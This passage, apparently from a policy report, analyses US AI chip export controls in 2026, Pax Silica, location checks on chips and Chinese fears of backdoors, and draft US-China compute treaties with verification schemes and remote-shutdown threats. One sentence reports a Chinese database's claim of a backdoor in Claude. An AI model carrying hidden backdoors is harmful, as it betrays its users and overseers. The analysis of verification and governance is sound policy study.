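When Washington withdrew the rule, it replaced a published quota with private deals, and rich countries with something to offer did better from the change than others. Rhodium Group had pointed out that the rule's goals overlapped closely with the new administration's own, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that Washington had given up on primacy.

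Companies with Chinese parents still needed a license under a requirement older than the Diffusion Rule, as guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed in May. But because the Diffusion Rule was not enforced, a company from Singapore could buy advanced chips without a license and rent their use to Chinese customers. According to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, data centers multiplied in such countries while the rule went unenforced.

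### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and the new rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted to China. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the UAE also need a licence, unless the deal involves only certain preapproved companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

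The new rule has no national quota. Officials decide each case, and Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that they also consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with BIS. This could let in more chips than the old cap did, or fewer, so governments can no longer plan around a known limit.

Under the exemption, Amazon could fill a data center in a Brazilian city with Nvidia chips without a license, while a Brazilian company with a data center in the same city would have to apply for one. The Diffusion Rule had a milder version of this preference and extended it to companies from other top-group countries. A government that only wants fast AI services nearby may not mind, but one that wants a domestic company in control would still object, however many chips American companies installed there.

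The other main part of the rule covers rented access to chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer's work among several buildings. The control also covers chips already in place if their owner later takes on such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had Chinese customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a license.

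This part of the rule counts computing power by the nationality of the company using it. Epoch AI's ratio of seven to one is based on location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor count toward Malaysia's total. Negotiators of a compute treaty would have to choose between these methods. If they capped only the chips in China, the cap would not cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If they counted by user, they would need data centers in dozens of other countries to report on their customers.

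BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in broader terms, saying it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The Business Times reports that Chinese companies can still rent computing power from data centers inside the United States. Washington can monitor those customers and cut them off, so the rule leaves Chinese companies some computing power but makes them depend more directly on American permission.

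### How much Chinese compute is at stake

Rimjhim Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate, reported by Nikkei Asia, that renting abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The institute forecasts that this share will be a third by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies then lost all of it and found no substitute, they would have two-thirds of the computing power they could otherwise expect.

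The real loss should be smaller because of the exemptions and because some operators will get licenses or evade the rule. The forecast is also uncertain, since the institute expects smuggled chips to make up a much smaller share than Epoch AI estimated for 2025, though their definitions differ.

Rented chips may matter more than their share suggests if Chinese developers use them for their hardest work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. This is one person's research, and he did not establish that all the chips were rented.

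### China's threat

China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was interfering in trade "between China and other countries", according to the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*. The same day, the commerce ministry asked the United States to return to consultation and said that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule still took effect on 19 November. On 23 November the foreign ministry only restated its position, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. China then extended the truce over minerals for a short period.

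Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong had expected targeted measures that would preserve the truce. He also expected Beijing to try to end its reliance on American technology within two or three years, which would change the balance more than any retaliation.

### The five states

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government could help with American checks on companies there, although it does not enforce other countries' export controls. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* gives figures from 2025 that explain why he was fairly relaxed about the volume of trade. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1 percent of the chips, because most of them went straight to other countries. Wong was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centers. His digital minister, Josephine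 Teo, met the head of BIS that day, and they agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore.

Malaysia had more to lose, because its data centers had attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators to comply, though he said the effect on individual companies was unclear. Malaysia had required permits to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, and shortly before the new rule it had said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

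Brazil's government had made no statement by 17 November, according to The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026). Thailand and Indonesia received much less coverage, and their positions are unclear.

None of this shows that the five governments think the rule is fair. They were about to apply for licenses from officials who would judge how cooperative they were. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them or blacklist companies. A Malaysian minister who privately agreed with Beijing would have had good reason to say what Johari said. Still, a compute limit needs third countries to comply, and these five did so within two days out of a mixture of dependence and fear.

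### Pax Silica

The day before BIS released its rule, ten governments signed a declaration in San Francisco on AI supply chains. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. All belong to Pax Silica, a group that the State Department launched in December 2025. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the UAE and the Netherlands attended the launch meeting without signing. The UAE joined the following month. By June 2026 the group had 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

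According to the State Department text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories to the declaration agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power and data networks. Sensitive technologies are goods, software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or economic leverage. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on subjects from adopting AI to securing it. The declaration does not cap chips or promise anyone a supply of them. It does not name China, but it refers to "economic coercion" and "non-market policies", which are common American complaints about China.

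The governments did not agree on a name for the technology. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. According to a footnote, some participants take this to mean artificial intelligence.

Asked about the declaration, the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*). She did not say that China would raise the matter at the coming summit. Her complaint was again about rank, and the declaration set no quantity that she could have objected to.

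American officials have said that Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, has also said that in the AI race the United States must ensure that "American-led systems are the global default", in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He told Congress that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them, New India Abroad reports. The name adds to the impression of American dominance, since its obvious model, the Pax Romana, was a peace that one empire imposed. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) sees some irony in the name. It is less accurate to call the group exclusive, since it has grown quickly and includes countries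 that trade heavily with China.

### Joining and building

Membership did not exempt countries from American controls. Singapore signed on 15 November and was on the list of diversion risks the next day, and the UAE also needed licenses. Israel was a founding member, but according to Holland & Knight, its chip designers cannot qualify for one of the categories that would let foundries handle their most advanced designs without a license.

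Governments join anyway because only the United States and its partners can supply the best chips in quantity, and members can at least argue their case from inside. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Israel's head of AI, Erez Askal, defended the declaration with the phrase "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that a small country can keep its technological independence only through alliances. Many members also fear China's control of minerals as much as they resent America's control of chips.

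Building its own computing capacity rarely gives a state an alternative to joining an agreement. The EU plans several "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and the UAE is building its campus in Abu Dhabi, but both need American-designed processors. A national data center protects a government if a foreign cloud company cuts off its service, but much less if a foreign government stops selling it the next generation of chips. For now, states that want their own compute have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

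Some governments hedge between the United States and China. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Kazakhstan as a Pax Silica member in June. In July, Kazakhstan was one of 29 countries that signed up to a Chinese-led AI cooperation organization, according to Fortune (2026). Brazil, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the June list. Their absence may have made it easier for Washington to impose licence requirements on them, but it can't be the whole reason, since Singapore was on the list and faced the same requirements.

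India has moved furthest. In less than two years it went from a cap of 50,000 chips to a place among Washington's closest partners in AI. It was missing from Pax Silica at the launch, as NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* noted, but joined in February 2026 during an AI summit in New Delhi. Helberg said there that the members were saying no to "weaponised dependency", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. The phrase suited India, whose carmakers had run short of magnets when China restricted rare earths in 2025. India then signed in San Francisco, and it is not one of the five countries in the November rule.

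India gave up very little with the declaration, which isn't binding. It can keep building its public stock of processors and stay in BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China. India has also accepted a privileged position before, despite having refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear apartheid. In 2008 it took a special waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arranged by the United States, that let it buy civilian nuclear technology while it stayed outside the treaty and kept its weapons. If a compute treaty put India in a lower group, it would probably complain of apartheid again. But it might well support a treaty that gave it a high quota, even if Brazil and Indonesia were left with small ones.

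## Location checks on chips and the fear of backdoors

A national quota on chips needs some way to check where the chips are. American lawmakers have proposed requiring location verification on exported AI chips. In 2025 Chinese officials cited that proposal as a reason to suspect that American chips already contained hidden controls, and they discouraged companies from buying one such chip. The dispute is only a loose guide to how China might react to monitoring under a compute treaty, because the American proposal would have monitored only exported chips and reported only to Washington.

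### How a location check works

According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the American bill would accept three kinds of location check: site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest.

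The signal method uses a chip's reply time to limit how far it can be from a server in a known place. The server sends a request, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce, using a secret key stored in the hardware. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the practical limit to about 1,000 kilometers. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, in the far south of China, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in China.

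A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since the network may just be congested. Using several servers narrows down the area, but usually to a country or region, not a building. A chip that stops replying may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or it may be broken or unplugged, so someone has to go and check.

The bigger problem for a compute treaty is that location checks reveal too little. They cover only chips that carry the device and appear on a register, so an American system would not count Huawei's chips. They also don't identify the user, so a processor in Malaysia returns the same location whether a local bank or a Chinese AI company is renting it. And because they don't show what a chip is computing, they can't verify a cap on the size of training runs.

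### The summons of July 2025

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, exporters would also have to report diversion or tampering, and stronger "secondary" protections would follow. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* interpreted this to mean that the bill could permit kill switches, which disable chips remotely. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

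On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips and software might contain backdoors, meaning hidden ways around their security controls. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a chip that Washington had just said it would let Nvidia sell to China again. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

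Neither ground was evidence about the H20. The bill showed what some lawmakers wanted, but Congress had not passed it, and it would have applied to future exports. The regulator named no expert and included no test results. Instead it asked Nvidia to prove that the chip had no backdoor. Finding one backdoor would be enough to prove the opposite, but no test can rule out every hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, count this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of verifying any AI agreement.

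Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and let nobody access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at least as much at Washington as at Beijing. He compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Reber did not object to monitoring software as long as the customer knew about it and consented.

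Chinese media continued to press Nvidia over security. Jiang (2025) reported that an opinion piece in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had demanded "convincing proof of security" from the company. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, disputes that People's Daily published such a commentary. ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* reports that on 9 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, described backdoors that could exist in the H20's hardware and software, which does not show that the chip has one.

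By then Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) said the advice was strongest for government and national security work. That emphasis fits a real security concern, since an official choosing chips for a military contractor doesn't need proof of a backdoor to avoid the risk. American officials have treated Chinese telecoms equipment the same way.

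But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese skepticism about the H20 had risen sharply after American officials said that selling it would help hold Huawei back. Beijing is also unlikely to have let leading AI companies import the H200 a year later if it had been sure that Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips. Most likely, the suspicion of backdoors was sincere but only one of several reasons, and officials could tolerate the risk outside sensitive work.

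### Tracking requirements by December 2026

The bill moved slowly until smuggling cases revived it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved it on 26 March, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

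By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defense act, but the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress had not yet voted on that package, but it has passed a defense act every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it.

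Nvidia did not wait for the vote. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses data from the servers and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Commerce Department can audit the results, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds. The software covered just over 100,000 chips, or roughly 2 percent of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. Its chief executive was about to face Congress over Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under criminal investigation for allegedly smuggling chips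 to China. (Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.)

When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it presented the software as an optional tool for customers to monitor their own chips. Within a year, some foreign customers had to use it. Nvidia announced the requirement openly, and the announcement included no power to shut chips down, so this isn't a backdoor. But the requirement supports part of what the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet its tracking requirements, although they never put this in writing. There is still no public evidence for the allegation about remote shutdown.

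Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. Companies would need a license to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. If the government could revoke or refuse to renew that license, it could in effect turn the chip off. A Chinese buyer who worried in 2025 that tracking would lead to remote shutdown could now point out that Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, is proposing something very close to that.

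### Why one device looks like two

An American official can call a location device a neutral measuring instrument, while a Chinese official can call it a foothold for a foreign power. Which description is more accurate depends on how the device works and who controls it.

Suppose an American company designs the device and builds it into its own chips. Chinese engineers can test it but can't be sure they have found everything it does. The company also controls the keys. One key identifies the chip and poses little risk. Another typically authorizes updates to the chip's built-in software, and whoever holds it may be able to give the device new functions. To believe a promise that the device will only ever report location, the buyer therefore has to trust both the company and the government that can give it orders.

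A device that can disable chips is a greater risk to their owner than one that only reports, because the other side could use it to cripple a data center in the middle of a crisis. With a device that only reports, the owner still has working chips after relations break down. Supporters of a treaty might want the power to disable chips because it would let them punish a violation without a blockade or an attack on the site. The weaker state would ask who decides that a violation has happened, and if the United States held the key, the U.S. government would make that decision.

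The Chip Security Act's coverage is also one-sided. It would give the American government information about chips abroad but give China none about chips inside the United States, where most of the monitoring under a treaty would take place.

The bill's supporters make it easy to read as a bid for American dominance. The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* opens by saying that American technology should be "the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, argues that signal checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That may well be right, but the group also recommends the checks as a way to keep American AI "dominant globally", and a Chinese reader has no reason to accept the first argument and ignore the second.

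Some American critics share the technical worry but not the political one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that mandatory location features would create new weaknesses in the chips and endanger allied countries that use them.

Americans distrust Chinese equipment too. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points to American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters. A government that restricts Chinese inverters is unlikely to allow a Chinese monitoring device beside its most valuable computers. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. She wants the two governments to cooperate on AI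 safety through shared testing methods, incident reports and emergency contacts, but she doesn't propose monitoring chips.

### Checks that a rival might accept

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their judgment rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites, that better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips needed, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses. The main verification methods differ in who controls them and what they reveal.

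| Method | Who controls it | What it can show | What it reveals to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking built in by the exporter | American company and government | Rough location of exported American chips | Location of every tracked chip |
| Satellite images and power estimates | Each state separately | Approximate size of large sites | What is already visible from outside |
| Checks each state runs on its own chips | The state being checked | Little, unless outsiders can test the results | What that state chooses to report |
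| Inspections of data centers | Both states or an international body | Number and type of chips at a site | Layout, equipment and security arrangements |
| Jointly designed devices | Both states | Whether computing follows agreed rules | Very little if the devices work as intended |

Only the first method makes China depend on an American supplier, and it is the only one Washington is close to requiring by law. It would do little for a treaty because China could fill its data centers with untracked Chinese chips.

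Rival states can most easily accept checks that each runs on its own chips, because these keep out foreign people and hardware. But this also makes the checks weak evidence. China could build a reporting system into Huawei's chips and the United States could use Nvidia's, but each would be reading figures from a device the other had designed. Such reports become useful when someone can compare them with satellite images or visit a few randomly chosen sites.

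Inspections don't depend on anyone's chips, and China already accepts them at its chemical plants. An inspector is also easier to control than a device, since the host can choose the route, stay in the room and escort the inspector out. Counting chips in a commercial data center would reveal little of military value. At a military site, even the number of chips and how they are connected could be secret, and American companies would worry just as much about Chinese inspectors near their model files. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least let inspectors count chips without entering a weapons laboratory.

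Jointly designed devices are meant to let a state prove compliance without revealing its secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which data centers install special-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data center that both states have verified runs the sensitive checks. In such a system, the hardware could record evidence of what the chips had computed. The shared center could then test a sample against the treaty's rules and report only whether it complied, so neither government would see the other's data or models.

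Hardware outside the AI chip has a political advantage because the same design could monitor both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. It could also be much simpler than an AI chip. If Chinese factories could make it, China would not have to trust an American factory. Each side could take apart some randomly chosen units and install others from the same batch, which would make it riskier to include a hidden function.

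In a precedent from nuclear arms control, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing secret details. A barrier inside the equipment reduced the measurements to a yes or no. The host had to be sure that the equipment leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged it. Engineers demonstrated working prototypes, but the governments never agreed to use them for routine inspections.

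Data centers would be harder to check, since the device would have to follow changing software on thousands of chips instead of measuring a sealed object once. Governments that wanted a limit sooner could begin with satellite images and inspections of commercial sites, which need no new hardware. Those methods could support a ceiling on the number of chips but not a reliable cap on training runs. They would also leave military computing largely unchecked, so each side would have to accept that the other might hide some chips at military sites.

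## Draft treaties that would cap computing power

Two American research groups have worked out in detail what a compute agreement between the United States and China might contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity, published the text of a treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of how such a deal could work, in July 2026. Both proposals would have China lead alongside the United States, but they differ on whether Chinese companies could catch up.

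### What MIRI's treaty would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Its main limits apply to single training runs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
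| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | Free |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones that large. The MIRI draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for a limit below existing levels, since that treaty made the naval powers scrap ships they already had. The comparison is loose, because the MIRI draft would not require anyone to delete a model. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because more efficient methods could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one.

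Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. The threshold fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone cheating with an unregistered cluster that small could therefore make little progress.

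By the same arithmetic, the Huawei site at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could pass the banned level in about three and a half hours. Registering a large site would not be enough, so inspectors would stay to check what its chips were computing. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Leaders, members and outsiders

The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. It would appoint the head of a technical body to coordinate the monitoring, and either country could veto that body's decisions. The rules in the MIRI draft sort countries into three groups:

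| | United States and China | Other members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Banned | Banned | Risk sanctions or attack |
| Medium-sized runs | Each can block a run in any member country | Need approval from both leaders | No way to get approval |
| Buying AI chips | Normally allowed | Normally allowed | Normally refused |
| Buying chipmaking equipment | Both leaders must agree | Both leaders must agree | Normally refused |
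| Surprise inspection at home | Can veto it | Can reject inspectors but not the inspection | Outside the system |
| Monitoring data | Receive all of it | No right to all of it | None |
| Changes to the treaty | Take effect when both agree | May suggest them | No say |

The rules treat the two leaders, the United States and China, equally on paper. An inspector from either country could stop a training run in the other, and neither country could outvote the other. Each could veto a surprise inspection on its own territory, while Brazil could not veto one on its own. Both leaders would also have to agree before the Council could find that either had broken the treaty.

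If the United States or China suspected the other of cheating, it would still have its inspectors at declared sites, its own intelligence agencies, and Article XII, which lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence, whether or not the suspect has joined the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions first. In theory, China would have a treaty right to bomb a data center in Nevada, but a strike on either country could start a nuclear war, so the threat would mainly affect weaker countries.

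Countries that never signed would face the same threat. MIRI's researchers cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or destroy its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Japan, by contrast, kept its battleships when it left the naval treaty.

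The treaty is fairer to ordinary members than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because it would bar everyone, including the leading countries, from training large models, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. India's charge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty amounts to apartheid would not fit this ban, but it would fit the new treaty's decision-making, which two countries could control indefinitely.

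Members could also buy chips, run existing AI models and develop specialized systems for uses such as medicine or driving. MIRI's researchers see a further incentive in members being able to own chips "without a protective response from other states", meaning that nobody would attack them for it. A government outside the two leading powers might reasonably see that as a threat.

### What happens to China's gap

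MIRI's researchers say one drawback of their treaty is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The terms favor China less than that suggests, because the American lead has several parts and the treaty treats them differently.

The American lead in AI models would stop growing but would not disappear. American companies could keep running their best existing models, while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. China would also have no right to use the American models, since the treaty gives members no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If the treaty had taken effect in early 2026, when Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, a gap of about that size would have lasted as long as the treaty did.

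The treaty sets no national cap on chips. The Council could limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth, which would nearly freeze the present ratio of chips between countries. But members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so the United States would have to give up most of its controls on selling them to China. The American advantage in chips would also matter less, because companies could not train above the limit however many chips they had. Extra chips would mainly let American companies serve more customers.

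The rules on chipmaking are the hardest part of the MIRI draft for China to accept. The draft requires the Council's consent for sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, so Washington could keep its present restrictions on China and use the treaty to justify them. The draft would also restrict research into better chip designs and manufacturing methods. It is unclear from the text whether a Chinese foundry would break this rule by working out how to make chips that a Taiwanese foundry already makes. If so, the treaty would keep China behind in chipmaking indefinitely.

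MIRI's researchers propose this because a country could otherwise join, build chip factories with imported equipment and then withdraw, and factories stay useful for much longer than chips do. That concern is unrelated to American primacy. The rule would apply to every member, and China could veto American purchases too, but it would still mostly affect China, which needs foreign equipment far more than the United States and its allies need Chinese equipment.

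The treaty would therefore offer Beijing chips, which it has recently been rejecting, but withhold the means to make them. In an appendix, MIRI's researchers also advise governments to act now to keep advanced chip development and supply chains "in a small group of countries", which a Chinese official would recognize as American policy since 2022.

China would gain authority, because its inspectors would work inside American data centers and it would receive everything the technical body learned, including about Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan complicates any such treaty because Beijing claims the island and would object to its joining as a state. MIRI's researchers suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under an agreement that includes the United States.

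### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the 90-page plan came out on 9 July 2026 and also sketches a "Plan B" of sabotaging China. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States agrees to regulate frontier AI jointly with China. Plan A is American advice to Washington, as MIRI's treaty largely is.

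MIRI's proposal would stop companies from training larger models, whereas Plan A would let models keep improving. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Plan A project, wants to replace a breakneck race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that computing power keeps growing under the plan, but only with permits. The regulators in the scenario want most progress to come from larger computers and as little as possible from better algorithms, so the slowdown depends on controlling large data centers.

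Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the plan, describes the monitoring in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). At least 98.5 percent of China's chips, and the same share of American chips, would be in audited "white sites", and auditors would work in the chip factories. The United States currently has about seven times as much computing power as China, so the 1.5 percent it could leave outside the system would also be about seven times as large as China's.

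Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. Even 1.5 percent of that, or about 30,000 H100s, could exceed MIRI's limit for a training run in less than ten hours. Plan A can tolerate this only because it expects the most dangerous progress to need far larger clusters.

Plan A would help China much more than MIRI's treaty would. Companies would have to publish their research findings, so Chinese developers could learn methods that American companies now keep secret, and the slower pace would give them time to use those methods. Buteau reports that many companies and countries would come close to the frontier. Plan A also treats this as a goal in itself, and warns that a few executives or officials could otherwise monopolize superintelligence.

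Some readers objected that open publication would speed up research and spread dangerous methods. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author replied that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Secrecy would also create a problem between Washington and Beijing, because if only they knew about a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it without the other finding out.

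### Chips as hostages

A mutual threat, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction", would enforce the deal. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and American chips would keep working only while China sent them encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centers would go to Canada. Each country could then stop the other's AI if it broke the deal, but would lose its own too.

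The plan needs such a drastic threat because it lets computing power grow while limiting what AI systems can do. Forethought, a research organization, compares the resulting stock of chips to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, a government could use all the chips for AI research at once, and progress might be far faster than if there had never been a deal.

Plan A would openly give each side the kind of remote switch that Chinese officials suspected was in Nvidia's chips. It would also make China's smaller number of chips less of a handicap, just as a modest nuclear arsenal can deter a larger one. MIRI's treaty allows for remote shutdown devices but does not guarantee this concession to the weaker side.

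It is still hard to imagine Beijing agreeing. China tells state-funded data centers to avoid foreign chips, yet it would have to move nearly all its AI computing to a NATO member. The United States would have to put its own in a country that borders only China and Russia. Dave Friedman, a newsletter writer, argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the threat might not even keep the peace. Nuclear missiles on submarines deter attacks because they can survive one, but data centers can't, so a government that feared losing its own in a crisis might strike or seize the other side's first, even over a false alarm.

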